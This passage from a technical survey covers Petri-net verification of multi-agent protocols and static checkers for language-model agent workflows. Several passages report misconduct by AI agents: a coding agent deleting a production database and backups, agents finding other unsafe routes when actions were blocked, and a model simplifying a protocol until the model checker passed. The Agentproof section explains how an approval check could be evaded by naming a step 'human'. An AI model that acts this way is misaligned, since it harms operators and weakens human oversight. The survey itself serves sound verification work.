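| Is a free-choice workflow net sound for one case? | polynomial time |
| Is a workflow net with resets sound? | undecidable |

Blondin, Mazowiecki and Offtermatt cite a then-recent result that the worst-case time needed to decide general reachability grows with the size of the net like the Ackermann function. This function grows faster than anything a program can compute using only loops whose number of rounds is fixed when each loop starts. No method can therefore handle every net of even moderate size.

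In a 1-safe net, each place has one token or none, so a program can store a marking in one bit per place. It can explore the net by remembering only the current marking and the number of steps taken, which is why reachability is in PSPACE. Reachability is also PSPACE-hard, in line with Esparza's rule of thumb that all interesting questions about such nets are, so it is PSPACE-complete.

The exact complexity of soundness was unknown for two decades, although some papers claimed that it had to be EXPSPACE-hard because liveness and boundedness each are. Blondin, Mazowiecki and Offtermatt point out that this doesn't follow, since two properties can be easier to test together than separately, but they prove that soundness is in fact EXPSPACE-hard. To show that it is no harder than EXPSPACE, they avoid testing liveness, which is as hard as general reachability. Instead, they use existing EXPSPACE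 methods to test whether the net extended with Restart is bounded and can always return to its starting marking. They also check whether some transition can start the process from i alone.

Surprisingly, soundness for every number k of simultaneous cases is easier to decide than soundness for a single case. If a net fails for some k, it already fails for a fairly small k, and the method can skip the slow test for boundedness.

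Boundedness and liveness are easier to check together than separately in free-choice nets. In these nets, any two transitions that share one input place share all of them, so a choice between them never depends on tokens elsewhere. Checking boundedness alone is EXPSPACE-complete for such nets, and checking liveness alone is coNP-complete, so no fast method is known for it. Checking whether a net has both properties takes only polynomial time. Adding Restart to a free-choice workflow net leaves it free-choice, so soundness can also be checked in polynomial time.

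The request-reply net is free-choice, but the nets for many protocols are not. The contract net is not free-choice because "Compare bids" and "Close with A" share the input place w but differ in their other inputs. The same problem arises whenever an agent waits for either of two messages that have separate places, such as an acceptance and a rejection. Most conversations in which one agent reacts to another's decision contain such a wait. A designer who wants to use the fast test therefore has to draw the protocol differently, for example with one place for the stage of the whole conversation.

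### Budgets that refill

The last row of the table covers workflow nets with reset arcs. Researchers had known for about fifteen years that most kinds of soundness are undecidable for these nets. Generalised soundness was the one open case until Blondin, Finkel and colleagues proved that it is undecidable too.

They also found a decidable property that lies between soundness for one case and soundness for every number of cases. Their procedure correctly reports either that a net is sound for one case or that it is unsound for some number of cases. If a net is sound for one case but unsound for some other number, both are true, and the designer learns only one of them. In the worst case, the procedure takes too long to be useful, with a running time in the same range as general reachability.

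Resets appear in agent workflows whenever a loop restores a used-up allowance. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) considers workflows in which each step has a limited number of attempts and an independent check decides whether the step is done. If a later step fails, a repair can send the work back to a finished step and make the used attempts available again. If each used attempt is a token, this empties the place that counts them, however many tokens it holds.

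Since no general method exists, Bhardwaj and colleagues look for conditions under which such a workflow always stops. The most important is that the whole workflow shares a single budget of R repairs. If every step had its own repair budget, two steps could restart each other forever, because each restart would refill the other's budget.

Their proof follows two numbers, the repairs left and the attempts left. An attempt lowers the second number. A repair may raise the second, but it always lowers the first, which nothing can raise. This cannot go on indefinitely. If step v may make m_v attempts, the total number of attempts is at most

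(R + 1) · (m_1 + m_2 + … + m_n).

Three steps with four attempts each and two repairs would make at most 3 × 12 = 36 attempts, and the operator can work this out before starting the agents.

A particular net with resets may still be checkable even though the general problem is undecidable. If a designer knows that no place can hold more than a certain number of tokens, the net has finitely many markings, and a program can list them whether or not the net has resets.

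Soundness would also be the wrong property for an operator who worries about cost. If two steps keep sending work back to each other but could finish whenever an attempt succeeded, their net may be sound even though the agents spend money without end. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove a different guarantee, that the workflow stops.

### Tests chosen from a net

All these checks apply to a net, and the implemented agents may not behave like it. *CPN4M*, by Gonçalves, Machado and colleagues, uses coloured nets to choose tests for the agents themselves. It maps a description in Moise+, a model of how a group of agents is organised, to a coloured net. It then generates test cases from the net and defines two criteria for how much of the net the tests should cover.

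*Automated Mapping Tool from Moise+ to Colored Petri Nets* (Machado, Zelindro and colleagues, 2024) automated the first step with a program that reads a Moise+ file and produces the net. A tester can then use the net to find paths to try. Mazouzi and colleagues' objection to automatic translation does not apply, because a Moise+ file is already in a fixed format. *Improving the Mapping of Moise+ to Colored Petri Nets* extends the mapping to the minimum and maximum number of agents for each mission. The same group's *A formal testing method for multi-agent systems using colored Petri nets* (Machado, Cardoso and colleagues, 2025) covers testing with coloured nets as a formal method for multi-agent systems in general.

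The choice of criterion matters for faults like the late bid. In the original contract net, three runs are enough to fire every transition:

- Call, A bids, B bids, Compare bids.
- Call, A bids, Close with A.
- Call, B bids, Close with B.

If the tester stops each run when the manager finishes, no bid arrives late and all three runs appear to succeed. A stricter criterion would require the tests to follow all twelve arrows of the reachability graph, including the one from K6 to K8, so some test would have to let B bid after the manager had closed with A. The tester would still have to check for unread messages to the manager at the end, since the manager has finished and reports no error.

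## Proofs from the structure of the net: invariants and information flow

Tests cover only some of the runs a protocol allows, and a reachability graph, which covers them all, is often too large to build. Structural analysis in the strict sense uses only the arrows of the net, without listing its markings. It usually produces a structural invariant, which *Verification of Component-based Systems with Recursive Architectures* (2021) defines as a set of markings that includes every reachable one and that a program can compute directly from the net. Any marking outside the set is unreachable, but a marking inside it may be unreachable too, as with the state equation.

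### Place invariants

Give each place p a weight y(p), and add up the tokens in the net, each multiplied by the weight of its place. If every transition puts in as much weight as it takes out, the total never changes, and y is a place invariant. In terms of the incidence matrix N, the condition is

y · N = 0.

The proof takes one line. Every reachable marking satisfies the state equation M = M0 + N · x, so

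y · M = y · M0 + (y · N) · x = y · M0.

For the request-reply net, the condition gives one equation per transition:

- Buyer sends: y(b0) = y(b1) + y(req)
- Seller receives: y(s0) + y(req) = y(s1)
- Seller sends: y(s1) = y(s2) + y(rep)
- Buyer receives: y(b1) + y(rep) = y(b2)

Four independent equations in eight unknowns have four independent solutions, and every other invariant is a combination of these. The solutions in the table use only the weights 0 and 1. Each total is 1 at the start, when only b0 and s0 hold tokens, so it is always 1.

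| Name | Invariant | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer | b0 + b1 + b2 = 1 | The buyer is at exactly one stage. |
| Seller | s0 + s1 + s2 = 1 | The seller is at exactly one stage. |
| Message | b0 + req + s1 + rep + b2 = 1 | At most one message is in transit, and none while the seller is working on the request or once the buyer has the answer. |
| Order | b0 + req + s1 + s2 = 1 | Either the buyer has not asked, or the request is in transit, or the seller has read it, or the seller has answered. |

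Every place appears in the table, so no place can hold more than one token, and the net is 1-safe. In Murata's general bound, a place p never holds more than y · M0 / y(p) tokens if no weight is negative.

The message and order invariants together prove that the buyer cannot finish before the seller has replied. If b2 has a token, the message invariant implies that b0, req and s1 are empty. The order invariant then implies that s2 has a token, which means that the seller has replied. Without the order invariant, the buyer, seller and message invariants allow nine markings, four of which are unreachable. One of these four has tokens in b2 and s0, so the buyer has an answer while the seller is still listening. The order invariant excludes all four. Overlooking an invariant weakens what an analyst can prove but does not make the result false.

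The method is more useful when the buyer asks ten sellers at once. That net has 59,051 reachable markings but only 53 places and 22 transitions. It has 31 independent place invariants, one for the buyer and three for each seller. The argument about b2 works for each seller separately, so the buyer cannot finish until all ten have replied. A program can confirm a given invariant just by comparing the weights on the two sides of each of the 22 transitions.

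None of the four invariants proves that a message arrives. They all hold in M1, where the request is in transit, and would still hold if the net stayed there forever. They also depend on a channel that loses no messages. If a transition "Request lost" takes a token from req and adds none, the message total can fall to 0 and is no longer an invariant. It still cannot rise, so at most one message is in transit. Murata proves that a net is bounded from every starting marking exactly when its places can be given positive weights such that no transition raises the weighted token total.

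The contents of the messages make no difference either, since they do not appear in the matrix.

### Transition invariants

A transition invariant is a list x of firing counts, not all zero, that leaves the marking as it was:

N · x = 0.

The request-reply net has no transition invariant, because nothing returns the token to b0. If the net had a transition that moved the tokens from b2 and s2 back to b0 and s0, firing each of the five transitions once would be a transition invariant.

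For an agent that has received a protocol, the absence of such an x can be a good sign. De Silva and colleagues have the agent look for harmful loops, and transition invariants of the local net are one way to find them. In the bidding net, t3 lets the assistant wait for a lower price. This loop is harmless, and it is not a transition invariant because each round uses up a call from the auctioneer. Adding a transition from c5 back to c2 creates a harmful loop, which is a transition invariant because firing t5, t7 and the added transition once each restores the marking.

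The agent can also catch loops that leave extra tokens behind by looking for firing counts with N · x ≥ 0, which is Murata's condition for a sequence that can repeat. If there are none, every run must end once messages stop arriving. This is because an endless run would reach a marking with at least as many tokens in every place as an earlier one, and the firings between the two would satisfy the condition.

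Transition invariants also give a test for liveness. If a net is live and bounded, it has a transition invariant in which every transition fires at least once, but the converse is false. The earlier net, in which a buyer pays only after receiving the goods and a seller ships only after receiving payment, has such an invariant if we add a transition "New round" that moves the tokens from c1 and d1 back to c0 and d0. Firing all three transitions once would restore the marking, but none of them can ever fire.

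### Siphons and traps

A siphon is a set of places in which every transition that adds a token to the set also takes one from it. An empty siphon therefore stays empty, and any transition that needs a token from it can never fire. The places payment and goods form an empty siphon because both start empty and each transition that adds a token to one takes a token from the other. Here the place invariant payment + goods = 0 leads to the same conclusion. If the seller sometimes shipped two parcels for one payment, the total would no longer be invariant, but the two places would still form an empty siphon.

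A trap is the reverse, a set of places where every transition that takes a token from the set also adds one, so a trap that holds a token never becomes empty.

Siphons and traps together can prove that a net has no deadlock. In a dead marking, every transition has at least one empty input place, so the empty places form a siphon. If every siphon contains a trap that holds a token at the start, no siphon can become empty, so a dead marking is impossible. Suppose the seller ships first in the net with single parcels and "New round", so that goods starts with a token. Each of the net's five loops is then a trap with a token in it, and every siphon contains at least one of these loops, so the exchange cannot deadlock. The buyer may still keep the goods and never pay, because an enabled transition need not fire.

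These methods also apply to protocols with any number of participants. *Computing Parameterized Invariants of Parameterized Petri Nets* (2021) builds on a technique that checks whether siphons, traps and a simple kind of place invariant rule out every bad marking for all numbers of participants at once. The technique works on a wide range of examples, but it cannot prove some correct systems correct. No algorithm can avoid such gaps, because the general problem is undecidable.

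### Two agents that move objects

Celaya, Desrochers and Graves (2009), in *Modeling and Analysis of Multi-agent Systems using Petri Nets*, applied invariants to agents that influence each other through their surroundings instead of through messages. They describe an agent by three functions. Perception turns the state of the agent's environment into a percept, the action function chooses an action for each percept, and the environment function gives the new state that results from an action. They also define agents with an internal state, but the agents they turn into nets have none. The translation works as follows:

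1. Create a place for each state of the agent's environment and a transition for each action.
2. If an action turns state s into state s′, draw an arrow from s to the action and another from the action to s′.
3. Put a token in the place for the initial state.
4. Join the agents' nets. If one agent's action changes another agent's state, connect that transition to the other agent's places.

Celaya and colleagues drew four nets of an example system loosely based on ants. Agent A fetches objects from the far end of a path. Agent B meets it on the way back, takes the object and carries it to the start.

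| Version | Places | Transitions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited objects, drawn by hand | 7 | 6 | 10 markings, no deadlock |
| k objects | 8 | 6 | deadlock when the objects run out |
| k objects, agents able to wait | 9 | 7 | no analysis |
| Unlimited objects, drawn by the procedure | 7 | 7 | 12 markings, no deadlock |

Celaya and colleagues found two place invariants for the hand-drawn net with unlimited objects. One has weight 1 on agent A's three places and on the place px, where the agents exchange the object, so agent A is always doing exactly one thing. The other has weight −1 on agent A's places, 0 on px and +1 on agent B's places. They consider the net bounded because each place has a positive weight in at least one invariant. That test is unsound if negative weights are allowed. If a transition adds a token to both p and q every time it fires, then p − q and q − p are both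 invariants and each place has a positive weight in one of them, yet both places can gain tokens without limit. The conclusion is still correct here, because the sum of the two invariants has no negative weights and covers px and agent B's places, while the first covers agent A's places.

With k objects, the net has no transition invariant, and Celaya and colleagues correctly conclude that it is not live. They could not use its invariants to show that it is bounded, so they reasoned about the net directly. Murata's weaker condition would have been enough to prove boundedness. If px has weight 2 and every other place has weight 1, picking up an object lowers the weighted token total by one and no other transition changes it.

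The agents are the same in both versions. The proof that they never deadlock depends entirely on the objects never running out, which Celaya and colleagues acknowledge is the strongest assumption in their model.

### Two meanings of "live"

Celaya and colleagues define a net as live if some transition can fire in every reachable marking. This is absence of deadlock, which is weaker than the standard definition of liveness. They also cite a theorem that every marked graph, a net in which each place has one incoming and one outgoing arrow, is live. Murata's version is that every marked graph is live from some starting marking. The exchange with "New round" and no token in payment or goods is a counterexample to the theorem as they cite it, because it is a marked graph in which nothing can fire.

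Their results also hold under the stronger definition. The hand-drawn net is a marked graph, and it is live because both of its loops hold a token at the start. In the net from the procedure, each agent can always get back to the point where the agents exchange an object, and every transition can fire again after that.

The difference would matter if agent B had a fault. In the net from the procedure, agent A can walk towards the start whenever it has an object, and this transition, tA3, returns the token it takes to the same place. Agent A therefore has an enabled transition in each of its three states whatever agent B does, so the net meets the weaker definition even if agent B never moves.

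Such a fault is easy to introduce. In this version, the printed decision rule for agent B makes it walk again when it reaches the start, instead of putting the object down. This is presumably a misprint, since an earlier version of the rule is correct. The misprint did not carry over into the net because the translation uses the environment function, which describes the effects of actions, and not the rule by which the agent chooses them. An agent B that followed the printed rule would get stuck after its first delivery, and agent A would walk with its second object forever. If agent B's last transition were removed to reflect this, the net would still be live under the weaker definition. But its only transition invariant would be tA3 alone, so the invariant test for standard liveness would reveal the fault.

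Transitions like tA3 cause another problem, because the incidence matrix has a zero wherever a transition takes a token from a place and returns it. If agent A needed a permission token to walk and then put it back, the entries for tA3 would all still be zero, and no calculation from the matrix would show that the agent cannot walk without the token. Murata therefore assumes that a net has no such loops, or that the analyst has removed them by adding an extra place and transition.

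The example is also very small. Two agents with three and four states have at most twelve combinations, and all twelve are reachable, so a program could list them instantly. The place invariants of the net that the procedure produces imply only that each agent is in one state at a time, which doesn't help with coordination. Structural analysis would save the most work in systems with many agents, which Celaya and colleagues left for future research.

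### A secret that shows in a message

Structural analysis can also look for leaks of information. Busi and Gorrieri developed a method for this, structural non-interference. It divides the transitions into secret ones, which an outsider should learn nothing about, and public ones, which the outsider can observe. A net is free of interference if its public behaviour is the same whether the secret transitions are blocked or active. Comparing the two behaviours directly is a hard problem, so the method looks for two kinds of place:

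- A causal place receives tokens from a secret transition and supplies them to a public one. If the public transition fires, the secret one may have fired before it.
- A conflict place supplies tokens to both a secret and a public transition. If the secret transition takes the token, the public one can no longer fire.

In the invented net below, an auctioneer sends a price and the assistant replies with whether its owner would pay it. The price arrives in the message place m, and g0 starts with a token.

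| Transition | Label | Takes a token from | Adds a token to | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u1 | none (receives the price) | g0, m | g1 | public |
| u2 | Pred[price within limit] | g1 | g2 | secret |
| u3 | Pred[price too high] | g1 | g3 | secret |
| u4 | Send[assistant, answer, auctioneer, yes] | g2 | g0 | public |
| u5 | Send[assistant, answer, auctioneer, no] | g3 | g0 | public |

The owner's limit never appears in a message, but the auctioneer can still learn it from the owner's answers. Places g2 and g3 are causal because a secret comparison puts a token in each and a public message removes it. "Yes" can follow only u2 and "no" only u3, so each answer reveals which comparison occurred. If the limit is one of 1,024 whole numbers, the auctioneer can halve the range with each question and know the limit after ten answers.

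An access list would not catch this, even if the owner had forbidden the auctioneer to read the limit. The list applies to Actions, and in this net the limit appears only in the Pred labels. The list would catch a net in which the auctioneer read the limit and sent it in a message, because the read would be a forbidden Action.

Causal places also help with the travel assistant's function Makechoice(), because an access list cannot restrict what the function's result discloses in a bid. Makechoice() uses private data, so the assistant can class the call to it as secret. Any path of arrows from the call to the bid then has to pass through a causal place between a secret transition and a public one. The assistant can mark the public transition unsafe and use safety propagation to find out whether it can avoid that transition.

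Conflict places leak less information in practice. Suppose an owner can secretly cancel a trip, and cancelling takes the token the assistant needs for its next bid. The auctioneer then receives nothing and, without a deadline, cannot tell a cancelled trip from a slow assistant.

### How strict the test is

Strict non-interference is too strong for most negotiations, because a useful bidder must let its owner's limit affect its bids. If the assistant replied "received" to every price, from a single place that both u2 and u3 fill, that place would still be causal, even though the auctioneer would learn only that the assistant had compared the price with something, which it could have guessed. To pass the test, the assistant would have to send its reply from a place that only public transitions fill, so no reply could depend on the limit.

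*On the Decidability of Non Interference over Unbounded Petri Nets* (2011) considers nets that have, besides secret and public transitions, "downgrading" transitions that release information on purpose. It shows that a program can decide non-interference even if the number of tokens is unbounded, by testing each pair of a secret and a public transition. An owner could use downgrading transitions to permit the answers to the auctioneer while forbidding every other leak.

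A place invariant can limit how much the answers reveal in total, which a permission of this kind does not. If we add a place "left" with three tokens and an empty place "given", and let u4 and u5 each move one token from "left" to "given", then left + given = 3 is an invariant and the assistant can answer at most three times. With three answers, the auctioneer can narrow 1,024 possible limits only to 128 by halving the range each time.

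If a net has no causal or conflict places, it is free of interference however many tokens it holds, because no secret transition can add or remove a token that a public transition needs. Finding such a place is only a warning, because the secret transition may never be able to fire, or the public one may never be able to fire after it. In a 1-safe net, there is interference exactly when a public transition takes a token that must have come from a secret one, or when the two compete for the same token. To test this, a program must follow actual runs, but only for the places already identified from the net's arrows.

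Even this exact criterion is in doubt when a place can hold several tokens. *On the Decidability of Non Interference over Unbounded Petri Nets* gives a run in which a public transition consumes a token produced by a secret transition, although another public transition could have supplied the same token. Since the tokens are identical, the observer cannot tell where the token came from, and the paper concludes that extending the criterion to such nets "seems problematic".

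The test also depends on how the assistant classifies the transitions, and on information travelling only along the arrows. In De Silva's labelled nets, information can also travel through the agent's memory, because an Action can write a value there. One branch of a protocol can write the owner's limit to memory, and a parallel branch can read it and put it into a message, without any arrow connecting the two. The assistant can close this gap by adding a place for each stored variable, with arrows to the place from every transition that writes the variable and arrows from the place to every transition that reads it.

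## Workflows of language-model agents checked before they run

A language model that organises a task by itself may loop, skip a required step or act before it has checked a condition, so developers often fix the order of the steps in advance. They use a framework such as LangGraph, AutoGen or Microsoft's Agent Framework to connect model calls, tools and human approvals in a graph called an agentic workflow. A program can check this graph before the workflow runs, much as de Silva's travel assistant would check a net from an auctioneer.

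### Graphs without tokens

A node in such a graph is a step, roughly equivalent to a transition with an Action or Send label. Some nodes are routers, which choose the next step as Pred labels do in a labelled net. Others pause for a person's approval. The steps also read and write shared variables, which serve as the memory that de Silva's scheme needs but does not describe.

The main difference between a workflow graph and a Petri net is that the graph has no tokens. Suppose a router sends each case to either step A or step B, and both lead to a step called "merge". In a net, if A and B add tokens to the same place, merge runs after either of them, but if they add tokens to separate places and merge takes one from each, it never runs, because the router picks only one branch. A workflow graph shows both versions as two edges into merge, and the framework's rules determine what happens, so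 a checker needs these rules as well as the graph.

Language models also make some decisions that a protocol designer would write into a net. *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares agentic workflows with ordinary business processes, where the designer typically fixes the possible next steps and the conditions for leaving a loop. In an agentic workflow, a model may return the name of the next step at run time, and that name may not match any step. A loop may end only when a model produces a certain value. The model also chooses its own tool calls, so a checker has to consider which tools the model can call at each step.

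Most tools that check these workflows do not use Petri nets. Some analyse the workflow graph directly, while others use TLA+, a specification language, or message sequence charts, a standard notation for communication protocols. Like Petri net analysis, these tools work out what can happen from a description of the permitted steps. A few frameworks, including Agentic-Nets (2026) and TB-CSPN (2025), run their workflows as Petri nets.

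### Twelve rules for faulty workflows

Chen and colleagues built APSIS, a program that checks workflows from six frameworks without running them. It works on graphs and uses no Petri nets. Their main example simplifies an incident in which two agents kept handing work to each other and ran up a bill of $47,000 in a run that should have cost less than $50. In the example, a step called "research" leads to "analyze", which leads to "verify", and "verify" always leads back to "analyze". LangGraph accepts this workflow because each step is correct on its own. If the workflow is drawn as a Petri net, a token that enters the loop can never leave, so the net violates soundness, which requires that a process can always finish.

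APSIS first translates a workflow into a common form with five parts:

- Steps, each of one kind, such as agent, tool, router, human or end.
- Edges, which may pass data, hand over control, represent one branch of a choice, or attach a tool to a step.
- Shared variables, each with a merge rule for the case where two steps write to it at the same time.
- Labels on steps and edges, which record, for example, whether an input is mandatory and what role an agent has.
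- The execution model, which describes when the framework runs each step and how it combines their results.

Twelve detectors then search this form for faults. Each consists of logical rules in which the left side holds if everything on the right side does. The detector for runaway loops is, in essence:

```
reaches(u, v)  ⇐  succ(u, v)
reaches(u, v)  ⇐  succ(u, w), reaches(w, v)
fire(C)        ⇐  scc(C), ¬bounded(C)
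```

Here succ(u, v) means that an edge leads from u to v, and scc(C) means that C is a largest possible set of steps that can all reach one another. In the example, "analyze" and "verify" can reach each other but neither leads back to "research", so C is {analyze, verify}. The condition bounded(C) holds if the loop has a valid exit. This loop has none, so APSIS reports a fault and names the two steps.

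The definition of a valid exit depends on the framework, and the test for one can be stricter than soundness. In the open-source project CopilotKit, APSIS found a step that repeats until a model sets a flag, with no limit on the number of rounds. The workflow could pass a soundness check and still run forever. Bhardwaj and colleagues' repair budget addresses this problem.

The detector for lost updates depends on a label. Condensed into two rules, its main case is:

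```
concurrent(u, v)  ⇐  u ≠ v, ¬reaches(u, v), ¬reaches(v, u)
fire(c)           ⇐  writes(u, c), writes(v, c), concurrent(u, v),
                     reducer(c, lastValue)
```

The last condition means that the variable c keeps only the latest value written to it. APSIS found this fault in an example workflow that NVIDIA ships with its NeMo Agent Toolkit. The workflow divides a batch among parallel steps, and each writes a summary to the same list, which had no merge rule. If two steps finished together, one summary could overwrite the other, or the run could abort. A small batch did not trigger the fault, so a quick test would have missed it. The maintainers added a merge rule without changing how the steps are connected, so a checker that examines only steps and edges could not distinguish the two versions.

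Taken literally, the definition of "concurrent" also covers two branches of a router, since neither leads to the other, even though the workflow may run only one of them. In a Petri net, tokens show whether branches are alternatives or run in parallel. Without that distinction, the rule can raise false alarms.

### How much the labels add

Chen and colleagues collected 861 reports from the public issue trackers of 13 frameworks and classed 783 as workflow bugs. These are bugs caused by how the developer wired the workflow, where the faulty version differs visibly from its repair in the graph or its labels. Only about a quarter of them are visible in the graph alone. In the rest, the graph looks correct, and the fault is something like a missing merge rule or an optional input that should be mandatory.

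To evaluate APSIS, Chen and colleagues paired 135 faulty workflows from this collection with their repaired versions. APSIS found 113 of the faults, a recall of 0.84, and wrongly flagged 11 of the repaired workflows. Its precision, the share of its warnings that were correct, was 0.91. They also ran several other checkers on the same pairs.

| Checker | Faulty workflows flagged | Repaired workflows flagged |
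|---|---|---|
| The frameworks' own validators | 0% | 0% |
| CodeQL, a general program analyser | 7% | 3% |
| CodeQL, extended to read the graph's structure | 17% | 6% |
| GPT-5.5 as judge | 80% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 as judge | 77% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V4 as judge | 88% | 67% |
| APSIS | 84% | 8% |

The language models found about as many faults as APSIS, but they also flagged half to two thirds of the correct workflows, which makes them hard to use as a gate before deployment. Their recall fell to between 39% and 44% when Chen and colleagues also required them to name the right category of fault. Each model had one call per workflow and no tools, and stronger models have come out since, so newer systems might do better.

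The gap between 17% and 84% overstates what the labels contribute, since the extended CodeQL analyser differs from APSIS in other ways. It is fairer to compare APSIS with and without the rules that use labels. Its structural rules, which also compare data types, found half of the faults on their own, and the rules that use labels found another 46 faults. The label rules helped most with stalled and runaway workflows, where recall rose from 0.24 to 0.81, and with shared variables, where it rose from 0.31 to 0.81. For data passed between steps, types were nearly enough, and recall rose only from 0.79 to 0.84. The labels matter for the same reason as in de Silva's nets, where the arrows alone do not show that a message contains a card number.

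The recall of 0.84 applies only to faults that a static check could in principle detect, because Chen and colleagues excluded other reports, such as those about model quality. They also developed their categories on reports from the same collection as the benchmark. Their search of more than 40 other open-source projects is a better test of whether the rules generalise. APSIS found 36 previously unreported bugs in these projects, of which the maintainers have fixed 33 and confirmed the other three. Chen and colleagues do not say how many other warnings there were wrong.

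In one of the 36 bugs, a person's approval could resume the wrong run of a workflow because concurrent runs shared a single slot for the current run's identifier. In a Petri net, coloured tokens would prevent this.

Chen and colleagues also describe an incident in which a coding agent tried to fix a configuration error and deleted a company's production database and its backups. The agent had a credential with too many rights, and nobody had to confirm the deletion. None of the twelve detectors, as described, requires approval before every destructive tool call. The closest ones check for coordinating agents that have their own tools and for approvals in the wrong order.

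### Whether every path passes a person

Xavier, Jolly and colleagues (2026), in *Agentproof*, do check for missing approvals. Agentproof also analyses graphs and does not use Petri nets. It reads workflows from LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and Google's Agent Development Kit and runs six structural checks:

1. The entry can reach every exit.
2. Every step that the entry can reach can itself reach an exit.
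3. Every step except an exit has an outgoing edge.
4. Every edge that leaves a router is conditional.
5. The workflow has a human step.
6. Every tool step declares its tools.

If a path check fails, Agentproof shows a path that leads to the fault. In one example, a developer adds a step that drafts replies to normal-priority emails but forgets to connect it to the step that sends them. Agentproof reports the path from the start through the classifier, the router and the handler to the draft, where the workflow stops. A monitor would detect this only if such an email arrived.

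The first three checks come close to soundness, but they follow one path at a time. The workflow in which merge waits for both branches of a router passes all three because every step has a path to the exit, yet it can never finish. APSIS has a rule for steps whose inputs can never all arrive. A soundness check on the corresponding net would also find the fault.

The human-approval check has two versions. The basic one only tests whether the graph has a human step anywhere. The stricter one starts from a list of sensitive tools, removes all human steps from the graph, and tests whether any path still leads from the entry to one of these tools. If so, that path avoids approval. For example, a workflow whose router sends large refunds to a manager and small ones straight to the payment tool passes the basic check but fails the stricter one. Safety propagation uses the same kind of search to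 test whether an agent needs its forbidden steps.

Neither version checks what happens after the person answers. If a single edge leads from the human step to the payment tool, the workflow passes the check even though it can pay after the manager refuses. A labelled net could prevent this with a Pred label that requires the manager's consent.

Agentproof recognises human steps in LangGraph by looking for the word "human" in a step's name. It would therefore treat a step called "manager_approval" as a model call, which might raise a false alarm, and it would count a model call named "humanize_reply" as an approval. This is a serious weakness because Xavier and colleagues also want to catch people who tamper with shared workflow definitions to get around an approval, and such a person could do so by putting "human" in the name of a model call. Xavier and colleagues have not tested the tool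 against deliberate evasion, and they plan to use LangGraph's own markers for interruptions instead of names.

Xavier and colleagues evaluated Agentproof on 18 workflows that they wrote themselves to include typical faults. The tool found structural faults in five. Ten had no human step, though a workflow that does not affect anything important may not need one. For the human-step check, they report one false alarm and a precision of 0.75, which implies three clear faults and six debatable cases. They acknowledge that the results show what the tool can detect, not how common these faults are.

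Users can also write rules about the order of events, which Agentproof checks on all paths through the graph. One of the sample rules is

tool:deploy -> F tool:approve

This rule is meant to ensure that deployments get approval, but it puts the approval after the deployment. Agentproof also reports a violation only if a second deployment comes before the approval, so a workflow that deploys once and never gets approval passes. The rule language has no direct way to require approval before deployment, so a user who wants that needs the stricter human-approval check.

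### A model checker that repairs protocols

In a LangGraph workflow, a central engine decides when each step runs. In some other systems, language-model agents run independently, send each other messages and compete for shared resources, so they can deadlock like any other distributed program. *TraceFix* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) has a language model write the protocol for such a group and uses a model checker, TLC, to find its mistakes. TLC explores the states that a TLA+ description can reach, which amounts to building a reachability graph without a Petri net.

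The procedure works as follows:

1. From a description of the task in ordinary language, Claude Opus 4.6 lists the agents, the locks on shared resources, and the message channels, with the types of message that each channel may carry.
2. It then writes each agent's behaviour as a program in PlusCal, a notation that a tool translates into TLA+.
3. TLC explores every order of events and every choice, within limits such as at most three waiting messages per channel.
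4. If TLC finds a fault, the language model receives the exact sequence of steps that leads to it and repairs the program. TLC then checks the new version.

TLC checks that no two agents hold the same lock, that the agents cannot deadlock, and that no locks are held and no messages are unread once all the agents have finished. The check for unread messages corresponds to the clean finish that soundness requires, and it would reveal the late bid in the contract net.

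Xia and colleagues ran this procedure on 48 tasks from 16 areas, such as software development and drug discovery. The first version of the protocol passed in 30 tasks, and the other 18 needed one to four repairs. Deadlocks caused 20 of the 29 repairs. The protocols had between 30 and 7.7 million reachable states, and TLC checked each in under a minute.

The largest protocol is for writing a survey paper. Four researchers request figures from a data analyst and send their drafts to a reviewer, and an editor assembles the paper. In the first version, the analyst stops after answering one request from each researcher. TLC found a 97-step sequence in which the reviewer asks one researcher for changes and the researcher requests new figures from the analyst, who has already stopped. The researcher then waits for the figures, the reviewer for the researcher, and the editor for the reviewer. In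 the repaired version, the analyst keeps track of which researchers have finished and stops only when all of them have.

Such repairs also help when agents run the protocols. For 15 tasks, Xia and colleagues compared a version of the protocol that had passed TLC with one that had not. Agents deadlocked or looped without making progress in 42 of 135 runs (31.1%) with the unverified versions and 19 of 135 (14.1%) with the verified ones. The difference was largest when they made some of the tools fail during the run, presumably because failures lead to the retries and revisions that designers overlook.

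### Why verified protocols still fail

TLC checks the PlusCal program, which the agents do not execute, so they can still deadlock even if the program cannot. Each agent has its part of the program as text in its prompt and is supposed to follow it, but a language model can read the correct steps and still take them in the wrong order. De Silva's assistant, by contrast, would update its own marking and could fire only enabled transitions.

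A monitor checks each agent's messages and lock requests while the system runs, but only against the list of permitted channels, message types and locks. It rejects a message on a nonexistent channel but accepts a permitted message sent at the wrong moment. Two agents that take permitted locks in the wrong order can still block each other. Xia and colleagues suggest recording each agent's current step so that the monitor could also enforce the order. In Petri net terms, this would mean tracking the marking, as the RMIT debugger does.

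Their comparison of four ways of running the agents shows that stricter enforcement has a drawback. They ran each arrangement 432 times across all 48 tasks, using a small model, gpt-5-mini, for the agents.

| Arrangement | Runs that met every objective | Runs with deadlock or livelock |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol in the prompt, monitor on channels and locks | 81.5% | 8.8% |
| Protocol in the prompt, no check on channels and locks | 69.7% | 21.1% |
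| A mediator handles all messages and locks | 44.7% | 4.5% |
| Shared chat room, no protocol | 29.3% | 32.6% |

The mediator prevents most deadlocks, but it cannot adapt when a tool fails unexpectedly, so more than half of its runs left some objective unfinished. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, reports a similar effect for safety rules. In one study, a system blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly because they found other unsafe ways to proceed. This finding comes from a single study, and the survey rates the evidence for most of the field's main claims as very weak.

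Some of the remaining failures may come from the limits of the check. TLC looks for states in which no agent can act, so it does not detect agents that keep exchanging messages without making progress. Xia and colleagues leave out liveness properties because a reviewer may legitimately keep rejecting a draft. For a few of the hardest tasks, TLC ran out of time, and the language model simplified the protocol until the check succeeded, for example by removing retries. The proof then covers a simpler protocol than the task needs, and in these tasks the verified versions did not clearly do better.

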